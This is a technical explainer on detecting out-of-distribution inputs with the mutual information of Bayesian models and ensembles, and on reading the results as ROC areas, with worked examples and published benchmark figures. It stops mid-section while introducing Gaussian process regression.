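# Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a Bayesian model's mutual information, and measuring the result by the area under the ROC curve

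## How a Bayesian model measures its own ignorance

Out-of-distribution detection means distinguishing inputs that resemble a model's training data from inputs that don't. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs will also label a photograph of a truck "cat" or "dog", because it has no other labels, so its user would like a warning. One common method uses a Bayesian model, which keeps many plausible settings of its parameters rather than a single best one. It scores each input by the mutual information (MI) between the label and the parameters, which is high when the plausible settings lead to confident but conflicting predictions. Researchers usually report the result as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one. How to interpret the AUC depends on what MI measures.

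### One setting of the parameters, or many

A classifier takes an input $x$ and returns a probability for each label $y$ on a fixed list. These probabilities depend on the classifier's parameters $w$, which in a neural network are mostly the weights on the connections between units. We write $p(y \mid x, w)$ for the probability of label $y$ given the input and one setting of the parameters. Ordinary training looks for a single setting that fits the training data $D$ and discards the alternatives.

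In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warned against treating the largest probability the resulting network outputs as the model's confidence. In their sketch of a two-label problem, the fitted function extends beyond the training data and assigns probability 1 to the first label for an input far from all the data. Many other functions fit the same data but behave differently far from it, and the single network doesn't represent them.

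A Bayesian model keeps the alternatives and weights them. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over parameter settings before any data, and multiplies the weight of each setting by the probability which that setting gives to the training data:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w).$$

The result is the posterior, the distribution over parameters after learning. To predict a label, the model averages the predictions of all settings, each with its posterior weight:

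$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

This average is the predictive distribution. Parameter settings that agree on the training data can predict different labels for other inputs, and the average then spreads its probability over several labels.

A spread-out average can arise in two ways. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, compare this to consulting several doctors. Every doctor may be too unsure to make a diagnosis, or each may be sure but disagree with the others. The doctors' average probabilities can be identical in both cases, but the difference matters to a patient and to anyone deciding whether an input is unlike the training data.

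### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a distribution $p$ over labels,

$$H[p] = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y),$$

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A certain outcome has entropy 0, a fair coin has entropy 1, and a uniform distribution over $C$ labels has the maximum, $\log_2 C$. The entropy of the predictive distribution, or predictive entropy, serves as the measure of total uncertainty about the label.

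Entropy alone cannot distinguish the doctors' two situations. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) describe a model that learns to predict coin flips. The best possible prediction gives each side a probability of one half, which has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, and more data cannot improve it.

So suppose that somebody revealed the right parameters. The training data would then have nothing more to add, as *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) makes explicit in its derivation, and the uncertainty left over would be the entropy of that one model's prediction, $H[p(y \mid x, w)]$. Nobody knows the right parameters, but the posterior gives a weight to every candidate, so one can average this leftover entropy over the posterior. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the parameters would, on average, reduce uncertainty about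 the label:

$$I(y; w \mid x, D) = H\big[\mathbb{E}_{w}\, p(y \mid x, w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{w}\, H\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big].$$

Moving one term across gives the split on which most of the literature rests:

$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_{w}\, p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\, H\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

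Both expectations are over the posterior. The mutual information is never negative, because the entropy of a mixture of distributions is at least the average of their entropies.

The two parts are usually called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and remains even when the parameters are known; the average entropy represents it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right parameters and could be reduced with more data; the MI represents it. These names are less precise than the algebra. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split a modelling convention, since a different model class or set of input features can move the same variability from one part to the other. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025)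 object that researchers use each name for several distinct quantities.

### Four models and two labels

The table shows an example with four equally weighted models and two labels, A and B. Each row gives the four models' probabilities for label A and the resulting quantities in bits.

| Probability of label A, model by model | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
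| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

When all four models give 0.99, there is little uncertainty. When all four give 0.5, the prediction is as uncertain as it can be, yet the MI is zero, because learning which model is right would not change the prediction. The standard real example is a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, which Smith and Gal use to show why predictive entropy raises false alarms on ambiguous but ordinary inputs. When two models give 0.99 and two give 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but nearly all of the uncertainty now comes from disagreement between the models. With three models at 0.99 and one at 0.01, the MI is already 0.74.

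In the last row, the models favour different labels, but the MI is only 0.12 bits because each model is itself unsure. One dispute over MI as a measure is whether this is a defect.

### Disagreement, or information about the parameters

The table suggests that MI measures disagreement among the models, and an equivalent formula supports this reading. MI equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each model's prediction and the predictive distribution. It is zero exactly when all models with nonzero weight make the same prediction. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), an application to classifying galaxies by shape, describes the condition for a high value as "confident disagreement".

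Mutual information has a second interpretation, which came first historically. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) studied active learning, in which an algorithm picks the inputs that a human should label next. They wanted the input whose label would, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Calculating that reduction directly requires the entropy over the parameters before and after seeing the label, which is infeasible to compute for large models.

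Their way out uses the symmetry of mutual information. The joint entropy of label and parameters equals the entropy of the parameters plus the average entropy of the label given the parameters. It also equals the entropy of the label plus the average entropy of the parameters given the label. Setting the two sums equal and rearranging gives

$$H[w \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\, H[w \mid y, x, D] \;=\; H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{w}\, H[y \mid x, w].$$

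The left side is the expected gain in knowledge of the parameters from seeing the label. Computing it requires a fresh posterior for every candidate input and every label that input might have. The right side is the MI as defined above, and computing it requires only the current posterior and entropies over a short list of labels. Houlsby and colleagues named the criterion Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, and many later papers use "BALD score" and "mutual information" interchangeably. Bickford Smith and colleagues trace the underlying idea back to Dennis Lindley's work on experimental design in 1956 and David MacKay's on active learning in 1992.

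We can check the equality on the third row of the table. With four equally likely models, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which is right. If the label turns out to be A, the two models that gave it probability 0.99 now have weight 0.495 each, the other two have 0.005 each, and the entropy of those weights is 1.08 bits. If the label is B, the weights are swapped and the entropy is the same. Either way, the label removes 0.92 bits of uncertainty, the same number as before. In the first two rows, every model gave the label the same probability, so the weights stay equal and the label removes no uncertainty.

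Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used the criterion to explicitly divide total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, and later papers cite this division. They studied regression, where the output is a number, and used the version of entropy for continuous quantities, so not all the limits on label entropies apply. Their experiments still help show what the score responds to. In one, they drew 750 inputs from three clusters, with few points in the gaps between them, and made the output noise vary with the input. The MI was highest in the gaps, but the total uncertainty did not identify them because it was dominated by the noise.

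In another experiment by Depeweg and colleagues, the model had to predict the next position of a simulated agent moving about a bounded square. The data were scarcest in one corner, but the MI peaked in a different corner, near an edge where crossing the boundary sends the agent back to the opposite side. Depeweg and colleagues explain that the motion there is harder to learn and so needs more data. The MI tracked how much the model had left to learn, which depends only partly on how scarce the data are.

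Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the dependence on data precise for large training sets. With two labels, the MI at an input is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{v}{2\,p(1-p)},$$

in units of natural logarithms, where $p$ is the true probability of the first label and $v$ is the variance of the predicted probability due to the limited data. The variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ training items, and so does the MI. The denominator has a less obvious effect: the same wobble in the prediction counts about 25 times as much when $p$ is 0.99 as when it is 0.5. The theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true source of the data, and that the data can single that setting out. Neural networks break the second condition, since many settings of the weights compute the same function. But within those assumptions the result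 covers any test input, so enough training data drives the MI towards zero on novel inputs as well.

### Estimating the score from a handful of models

No one can carry out the integral over the posterior of a neural network exactly. In practice one draws $T$ settings of the parameters, $w_1, \dots, w_T$, runs the input through each, and puts averages in place of expectations:

$$\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t), \qquad \hat I = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big[p(y \mid x, w_t)\big].$$

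This is the calculation in the table, and Smith and Gal give it in this form. All the difficulty lies in getting the $w_t$.

The most direct way is to train several networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) start each network from different random weights, train it on the full training set in a different random order, and average the predicted probabilities. They recommend five networks as a default. Performance got worse when they gave each network its own random resample of the data, the classical way to make an ensemble diverse, which they connect with the fact that such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct items. They offered the method as an alternative to Bayesian networks, but later researchers treat the members as samples from a posterior. Kirsch (2024) points out in *(Implicit)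 Ensembles of Ensembles* that the estimate for such an ensemble is the mutual information between the label and the index of a randomly chosen member.

Networks that differ only in their random seeds vary because training is random, whereas a posterior is wide because data are limited, so it is unclear whether such networks can be treated as posterior samples. Jain and Bates compared the two sources of variation by retraining ensembles on randomly reweighted versions of the training data and splitting the resulting MI into a part due to the reweighting and a part due to the seeds. The seeds accounted for most of the MI in their experiments. This partly explains why ensembles work, but it may not hold for tasks they didn't try. Their proof that the combined estimate approaches the Bayesian MI also needs conditions much like those of the $1/n$ result.

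Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, and Monte Carlo dropout avoids this by using a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani showed that a network trained with dropout approximates a particular Bayesian model, with each random pattern of missing units acting as a draw from an approximate posterior. Monte Carlo dropout therefore leaves dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network $T$ times, and treats the results as predictions from $T$ models. The method works on any network that already uses dropout, with no retraining.

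Gillis and Trappenberg survey other ways to approximate the posterior. Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions, typically an independent bell curve for each weight, and adjusts it to match the posterior as closely as possible. Each weight then needs a mean and a width, which doubles the number of parameters to learn. The Laplace approximation trains one network as usual, then fits a bell curve around the solution, using the curvature of the training loss to set its width. Practitioners often apply it only to the last layer, which reduces computation but ignores uncertainty about the features that earlier layers compute. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves randomly through the parameter space and, if run long enough, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It is the most accurate of these methods but far too slow for most large networks. Researchers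 disagree about how well the faster methods approximate the true posterior, especially in large networks.

### What values the score can take

The MI is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the sampled models' predictions. That average is never negative, so the MI cannot exceed the predictive entropy, and a model whose averaged prediction is confident has low MI whatever the input. The predictive entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of labels. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) adds that the estimated MI cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of sampled models. With ten labels, the MI could in principle reach 3.32 bits, but the estimate from an ensemble of five models cannot exceed 2.32 bits.

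With only one sampled model, the mutual information (MI) is at most $\log 1 = 0$. The average prediction is that model's prediction, so the entropy of the average equals the average entropy, and their difference, the MI, is zero for every input. A single deterministic network therefore always has zero MI, however uncertain its output looks, and the method needs dropout or some other source of variation to work.

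Small samples also make the score coarse. Christensen and colleagues show that when every sampled model is fully confident, the score can take only a few values, one for each distinct entropy that a split of the votes can produce. With five such models and two labels, the votes can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the score can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Real networks are rarely fully confident, but they come close enough that their scores cluster around such values.

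Christensen and colleagues prove that, with independent samples, the MI estimate is on average too low and its expected value never falls as the sample grows. Suppose half of the posterior gives label A probability 0.99 and the other half gives it 0.01, so that the true MI is 0.92 bits. Two sampled models will come from the same half of the posterior half of the time, giving an estimate of 0. Otherwise the estimate is 0.92, so the average is 0.46. With four samples the average rises to 0.71. This bias harms detection more than a constant shift would, because it greatly lowers the estimates for inputs on which plausible models disagree and leaves them unchanged where all plausible models agree. Some disputed inputs therefore get the same estimate as inputs with no disagreement.

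The jackknife, an old statistical correction that Christensen and colleagues apply here, can partly remove the bias. It multiplies the full estimate by $T$ and subtracts $T-1$ times the average of the estimates that leave out one model each, so it requires no further runs of the models. In the two-sample example it doubles every estimate, which happens to make the average exactly right, but any input on which the two models differ now scores 1.84 bits, well above the 1 bit that two labels allow. The correction therefore suits averages over many inputs better than the score of one input. Christensen and colleagues use it to compare trends across ensemble sizes and caution that it may not remove the bias when samples are few.

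### Three things "seen" can mean

People often describe the method as telling seen inputs from unseen ones, but these two labels cover at least three cases. For the classifier trained on one collection of cat and dog photographs, an input may be a training photograph, a photograph from the same collection that wasn't used in training, or a photograph of a familiar kind of animal from a new source, such as a cat filmed by a security camera at night.

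Researchers on detection draw the line between familiar and novel inputs after the second case. A familiar, or in-distribution, input comes from the same source as the training data, whether or not it was itself a training item. A novel, or out-of-distribution, input comes from a different source or is of a new kind, so the night-time cat and the truck both count as novel. This boundary matters in practice because, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains, models tend to do well on new inputs from the training distribution and usually do much worse when conditions change. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise cars partly by the highway behind them can fail on a car in front of anything else.

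The MI is not defined to separate familiar inputs from novel ones. Its formula does not compare $x$ with a list of training inputs, so it doesn't test whether a particular photograph was in the training set. Training on an item tends to make the plausible models agree more about it, which may lower its score a little, but if the model generalises well, a new photograph from the same collection will score much the same. A familiar input can also score high if it is rare, as did inputs in the gaps between clusters in the experiment by Depeweg and colleagues, which came from the same source as the rest. A novel input can score low if the plausible models all recognise it. For example, if they all recognise the night-time cat by its ears, they will correctly agree that it is a cat.

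## From a threshold to the ROC curve and its area

The definition of MI doesn't guarantee that novel inputs will score higher than familiar ones, so researchers have to check whether they do. They collect inputs of both kinds, compute the MI of each, and measure how well the scores separate the two groups.

### Hits and false alarms

To turn the score into a detector, one picks a threshold $t$ and flags every input whose MI exceeds it. Flagging a novel input is a hit, and flagging a familiar one is a false alarm. The true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) count them:

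$$\text{TPR}(t) = \frac{\text{novel inputs with MI above } t}{\text{all novel inputs}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(t) = \frac{\text{familiar inputs with MI above } t}{\text{all familiar inputs}}.$$

Each rate is a share of its own group, so neither depends on the ratio of familiar to novel inputs in the test. This makes experiments easier to compare, but it becomes a problem when novel inputs are rare and somebody has to act on the flags.

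Suppose four familiar inputs have MI scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30 bits, and four novel inputs have scores of 0.04, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60 bits. A threshold of 0.10 flags three of the four novel inputs and one of the four familiar ones, so the true positive rate is 3/4 and the false positive rate is 1/4. The false alarm, at 0.30, might be a rare kind of familiar input that the model has not yet learned well. The miss, at 0.04, might be the night-time cat that every plausible model recognises.

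Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.03 catches the missed input but also flags the familiar input at 0.05, giving a detection rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1/2. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.40 instead removes the one false alarm but misses the novel input at 0.20, giving a detection rate of 1/2 and a false-alarm rate of 0. No threshold catches every novel input without a false alarm, because the scores of the two groups overlap.

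### Moving the threshold

The choice of 0.10 was arbitrary, and a different choice could make the same score look cautious or trigger-happy. The ROC curve avoids the choice by using every threshold. We start with a threshold above all eight scores, where the detector flags nothing, and lower it past one input at a time:

| Threshold falls past | Kind of input | False positive rate | True positive rate |
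|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | novel | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0.45 | novel | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.30 | familiar | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0.20 | novel | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.05 | familiar | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0.04 | novel | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.02 | familiar | 3/4 | 1 |
| 0.01 | familiar | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Each novel input moves the curve up by a quarter, and each familiar input moves it right by a quarter. The curve starts in the bottom left corner and climbs halfway up the left side. It then steps right, up, right and up again to reach the top edge, which it follows to the top right corner.

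If all the novel inputs had outscored all the familiar ones, the curve would have gone straight up the left side and then across the top. If a score is unrelated to novelty, inputs of both kinds pass the threshold at about the same rate as the threshold is lowered, so the curve stays close to the diagonal. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from the radar engineers who developed the curve during the Second World War to judge how well their equipment detected enemy objects.

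### The area is a count of pairs

The area under the curve (AUC) reduces the whole plot to one number. In the example, the curve covers four columns, each a quarter wide, with heights 1/2, 3/4, 1 and 1:

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac14\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac34 + 1 + 1\right) = \tfrac{13}{16} = 0.8125.$$

We can get the same area without drawing the curve. We pair each novel input with each familiar input, which makes 16 pairs, and find the fraction in which the novel input has the higher score. The novel inputs at 0.60 and 0.45 each outscore all four familiar inputs, the one at 0.20 outscores three, and the one at 0.04 outscores two, so the fraction is 13/16.

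Dividing the plot into a grid of 16 equal cells shows why the two calculations agree. Each column belongs to one familiar input, because the curve moves right only when the threshold passes one. The curve's height over that column is the share of novel inputs with higher scores, since the threshold has already passed those. So the column has one cell under the curve for each of those novel inputs, and the 13 cells under the whole curve match the 13 pairs. The argument works for any number of inputs. As the samples grow, the area approaches the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one.

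Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists, who were using the curve to compare imaging systems but had no intuitive explanation of its area. Hanley and McNeil credit the probability interpretation to work by Green and Swets on experiments in which a person sees or hears two stimuli and must say which one contains a signal. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the two score distributions, so it applies to MI even though a bell curve describes MI values badly. These values cannot be negative and often cluster near zero.

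The count of correctly ordered pairs also has a long history in statistics as the Mann–Whitney statistic, which researchers use to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than values in another. With novel scores $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and familiar scores $b_1, \dots, b_n$,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S(a_i, b_j), \qquad S(a,b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a > b \\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } a = b \\ 0 & \text{if } a < b. \end{cases}$$

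### Ties

The middle line of that definition deals with ties. If a novel and a familiar input have the same score, no threshold can separate them, so the curve passes both at once by moving diagonally across a cell. The pair therefore adds half a cell to the area. If the novel input in the example had scored 0.05 rather than 0.04, it would have tied with a familiar input, and the AUC would have been 13.5/16, or about 0.84.

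Hanley and McNeil's data contain many ties. A reader rated brain scans of 109 patients, 58 healthy and 51 diseased, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of the 2,958 possible pairs of one healthy and one diseased patient, the reader rated the diseased patient higher in 2,487 and tied the two in 310, which gives an AUC of 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings has a larger area, 0.911, because the ties produce straight diagonal segments that lie below the curve a finer scale would give.

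Ties also matter for MI, because a small ensemble's coarse scores can produce many ties in a large test. A single deterministic network always has zero MI, so every pair ties, the ROC curve is a diagonal line, and the AUC is exactly 0.5 however accurate the network is.

### Only the order matters

The formula depends only on which score in each pair is larger, so applying the same strictly increasing function to every score leaves the AUC unchanged. In the example, 13 of the 16 pairs are still ordered correctly if we measure MI in natural units instead of bits, take its square root, or replace the eight scores with their ranks from 1 to 8. The threshold must be transformed in the same way to flag the same inputs. If the scores are squared, for example, a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.01.

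With two sampled models, the jackknife correction from the previous section doubles every MI estimate, which keeps the inputs in the same order and so leaves the AUC unchanged. With more models, the correction scales the estimates for different inputs by different factors, so the order can change.

The AUC can change when the new score isn't a strictly increasing function of the MI. Dividing each input's MI by its predictive entropy can reorder the inputs, because the result doesn't depend on the MI alone. Rounding the MI can create ties. For example, if we keep only the detector's yes-or-no answer at the threshold of 0.10, nine pairs are ranked correctly and six tie, and the AUC drops from 0.8125 to 0.75.

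So a model can have a high AUC even if its MI values are far too small, or differ between the two groups only in the third decimal place. The AUC also doesn't provide a threshold, and two models with the same AUC may need very different ones.

### When the area is below one half

An AUC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank novel inputs below familiar ones. This can happen with MI if the models' predictions differ on some familiar inputs but are confident and identical on most novel ones. Flipping the sign of the score swaps the right and wrong pairs, while ties still count half, so the new AUC is 1 minus the old one. A score with an AUC of 0.1 therefore separates the groups as well as one with an AUC of 0.9, provided that one knows to flip its sign.

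A researcher has to know which direction of the score indicates novelty before seeing the novel inputs. Suppose a score is unrelated to novelty, and a researcher tests it on four familiar and four novel inputs, then keeps whichever direction gives the larger area. Averaged over all possible orderings of the inputs, the reported AUC is 0.675, whereas fixing the direction in advance would give 0.5. pROC, a popular software package for ROC curves, has a similar bias by default because it chooses the direction by comparing the medians of the two groups. According to pROC's *Frequently asked questions*, randomised data will then give an AUC above 0.5 on average, and the remedy is to state the direction explicitly.

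In theory, higher MI, which means more disagreement, should indicate a novel input. An AUC of 0.3 is therefore evidence against the method on that test. A reversed detector, which treats lower MI as the sign of novelty, would need to be tested on a fresh set of novel inputs.

### How uncertain an AUC from few inputs is

The AUC of 0.8125 comes from only eight inputs, and a score unrelated to novelty would do at least this well one time in ten. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight ranks belong to the novel inputs. If the score were unrelated to novelty, all 70 would be equally likely, and seven of them give an AUC of 13/16 (0.8125) or more.

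The 16 pairs make the sample look larger than it is. They share inputs, so a single unusual familiar input, like the one at 0.30, affects four pairs at once. The standard error that Hanley and McNeil use takes this into account. Writing $\theta$ for the true AUC, $m$ for the number of novel inputs and $n$ for the number of familiar ones, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (m-1)(Q_1 - \theta^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - \theta^2)}{mn}}.$$

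Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random novel inputs both outscore one random familiar input, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random novel input outscores two random familiar inputs. If the pairs were independent, only the first term would remain.

One can estimate $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ from the data. To plan a study before there are any data, Hanley and McNeil recommend the values that follow from assuming exponential distributions of scores:

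$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}.$$

They found that the standard error depends mostly on $\theta$ and only slightly on the assumed distribution, and that this choice of distribution errs slightly on the side of caution at areas of 0.8 or more. For the eight-input example, the formula gives a standard error of 0.16, whereas treating the 16 pairs as independent would give 0.10. The usual 95% interval of about two standard errors would run from 0.49 to 1.13, above the maximum AUC of 1. Hanley and McNeil warn of this problem and advise an asymmetric interval for small samples. In their simulations, estimated areas had a longer tail towards 0.5, especially when the true area was close to 1.

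Halving the standard error of an AUC estimate takes four times as many inputs. At a true AUC of 0.85, their formula gives a standard error of 0.044 with 40 inputs of each kind and 0.036 with 60. Comparing two detectors requires more inputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs 176 inputs of each kind for each detector. This figure assumes that each detector gets its own inputs. Novelty experiments usually give every detector the same inputs, so a paired analysis can find the difference with fewer.

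### The standard protocol

Tests of novelty detection rarely run short of inputs, because they use whole public datasets. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide a typical example in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*. They wanted to compress an ensemble of networks into a much smaller model without losing the information in the members' disagreements. To test whether that information had survived, they used novelty detection, with a score they call "predictive mutual information". Its formula is the MI estimate from the previous section.

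Their procedure has these steps:

1. Train the models on one dataset. Park and colleagues used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.
2. Compute the MI of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. These are familiar inputs, though the models never trained on them.
3. Compute the MI of each test image in a different dataset, which supplies the novel inputs. They used three such datasets in turn: SVHN (26,032 photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (10,000 photographs of a hundred other kinds of objects) and Tiny ImageNet (10,000 photographs of two hundred kinds).
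4. Label every familiar image 0 and every novel image 1. These labels record only which dataset an image came from, and the models never see them.
5. Compute the AUC of the MI scores against these labels.
6. Repeat everything with different random seeds, here five, and report the mean AUC with its standard error.

Park and colleagues compared five ways of compressing an ensemble of four "teacher" networks into one or more "student" networks. The small ensemble trains a smaller network to imitate each teacher. Hydra gives the students a shared body and separate output layers, and Latent Batch Ensemble gives them shared weights with small individual adjustments. Proxy-EnD² trains one network to predict, for each image, a distribution of label probabilities that resembles the spread among the teachers. The deep latent factor model, which Park and colleagues proposed, also uses one network. For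 each image, it outputs an average prediction and a set of coefficients, and multiplying those coefficients by fresh random numbers generates new ensemble members on demand.

The table gives the mean AUC for each method, with the standard error over seeds in brackets.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher ensemble | 0.940 | 0.860 | 0.940 |
| Small ensemble | 0.909 (0.004) | 0.800 (0.004) | 0.796 (0.002) |
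| Hydra | 0.718 (0.011) | 0.664 (0.008) | 0.671 (0.006) |
| Latent Batch Ensemble | 0.833 (0.025) | 0.811 (0.013) | 0.815 (0.014) |
| Proxy-EnD² | 0.843 (0.034) | 0.843 (0.018) | 0.846 (0.018) |
| Deep latent factor model | 0.936 (0.021) | 0.836 (0.006) | 0.829 (0.007) |

For the deep latent factor model, a random SVHN house number has a higher MI than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 94% of the time. This nearly matches the teacher ensemble, although the model has 0.18 million parameters and the teacher has 1.48 million. The model's lead over the other students is less certain. On SVHN, it is ahead of the small ensemble by 0.027, only slightly more than its own standard error. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Proxy-EnD² has a higher mean, but by less than its standard error. Hydra is clearly worse than the rest in this experiment.

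Hydra labels 93.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, close to the deep latent factor model's 93.4%, yet their AUCs on SVHN differ by 0.22. Park and colleagues argue that small students lose much of the variation among their teachers, and that sharing weights reduces that variation further. If this loss had only shrunk every MI by the same factor, the AUC would not have changed, so Hydra must also have changed the order of the images when ranked by MI.

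The Latent Batch Ensemble row is puzzling because its AUCs are above 0.8. Park and colleagues say the method averages its members into a single network before making predictions, and a single network has an AUC of exactly 0.5 under this score. The reported figures presumably come from the members before averaging. The teacher's result on Tiny ImageNet is also odd because it is 0.08 higher than on CIFAR-100, while every student's results on the two datasets differ by less than 0.01. Park and colleagues give no standard error for the teacher, so it is hard to say whether the gap would remain if the teacher were retrained.

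The AUC varies far more here with retraining than with the sample of test images. Hanley and McNeil's formula takes the scores as given and estimates how much the AUC would vary with another draw of inputs. For the deep latent factor model on SVHN, this standard error is about 0.001. The standard error over seeds is 0.021, about seventeen times as large. The AUC of a single trained model evaluated on tens of thousands of images can therefore look exact to three decimal places, even though retraining would change the second.

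Other researchers run the same protocol with different scores. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) trained on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 and SVHN as novel data, which they describe as standard practice. Novelty is relative to the training data, so CIFAR-100 images can be familiar in this paper and novel in another. Their score was the largest label probability in the averaged prediction. A high value indicates a familiar input, whereas high MI indicates an unfamiliar one. This score can also be computed for a single network, which reached an AUC of 0.756 with CIFAR-10 as the novel data.

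Their results for Monte Carlo dropout show how unstable a method can be across seeds. Over five runs, the AUC averaged 0.566 on CIFAR-10, with a spread of 0.103, and 0.523 on SVHN, with a spread of 0.124. The SVHN runs could not have that mean and spread unless at least one AUC was below 0.5, which means that the score in that run ranked house numbers as more familiar than the photographs the network had been trained to recognise. Reversing the score only in such runs would have raised the average and made the method look better than it was.

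## The case for mutual information as a test of novelty

Researchers who use MI to detect novelty expect it to be higher on novel inputs. Training data make the plausible models agree on inputs similar to those data, but the models can differ elsewhere, so disagreement between them should indicate that an input is unfamiliar.

### Why models should agree near the data

Parameter settings that fit the training labels poorly lose posterior weight quickly. Suppose two settings start with equal weight, and the training data include ten photographs of tabby cats. One setting gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on each photograph, and the other gives it 0.5. After the ten labels, the first setting has $(0.9/0.5)^{10}$, or about 357, times the weight of the second. The settings that keep substantial weight must give similar predictions on those photographs. If predictions vary smoothly with the input,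 these settings will also agree on an eleventh tabby that resembles the ten.

The training data contain cats and dogs but no trucks. Two settings that make the same predictions on all of the training data therefore keep their relative weights, even if one predicts with near certainty that a truck is a cat and the other that it is a dog. A flexible network has many such settings. If the posterior still gives them substantial weight, the MI is low for the tabby and high for the truck.

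Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, give the same reason for using ensembles, which is that the members agree near the training samples and diverge far from them. Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, argue instead from the definition of epistemic uncertainty. Training on a novel input would have reduced the model's uncertainty about it, so without that training the uncertainty should still be high. The 2026 paper on *probly*, a software library for uncertainty estimation, calls an input from an unseen distribution "the prototypical case of ignorance".

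Ancell and colleagues also checked the idea on artificial images. Each had a noisy background, and half also contained a bright spot. A Bayesian network had to predict the spot's brightness, with zero for images that had none. Because the network predicted a number, they measured epistemic uncertainty by the spread of 100 sampled predictions rather than by MI. This spread tended to be low for images that were well represented in the training data, such as the blank ones, and high for images that were not. The estimated noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, was instead highest for blank and faint images, where the background obscures the correct brightness however many examples the network has seen.

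The argument requires two assumptions beyond Bayes' rule. The model must be flexible enough to change its predictions on trucks while still fitting cats and dogs well, and the prior must give substantial probability to parameter settings that do this. Researchers disagree about whether neural networks meet these conditions, but one can check the argument step by step for a simpler model.

### A case where the formula is exact

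Gaussian process regression is a Bayesian method that predicts a number and puts its prior on functions directly, rather than on network weights. Under this prior, the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. The squared-exponential kernel is

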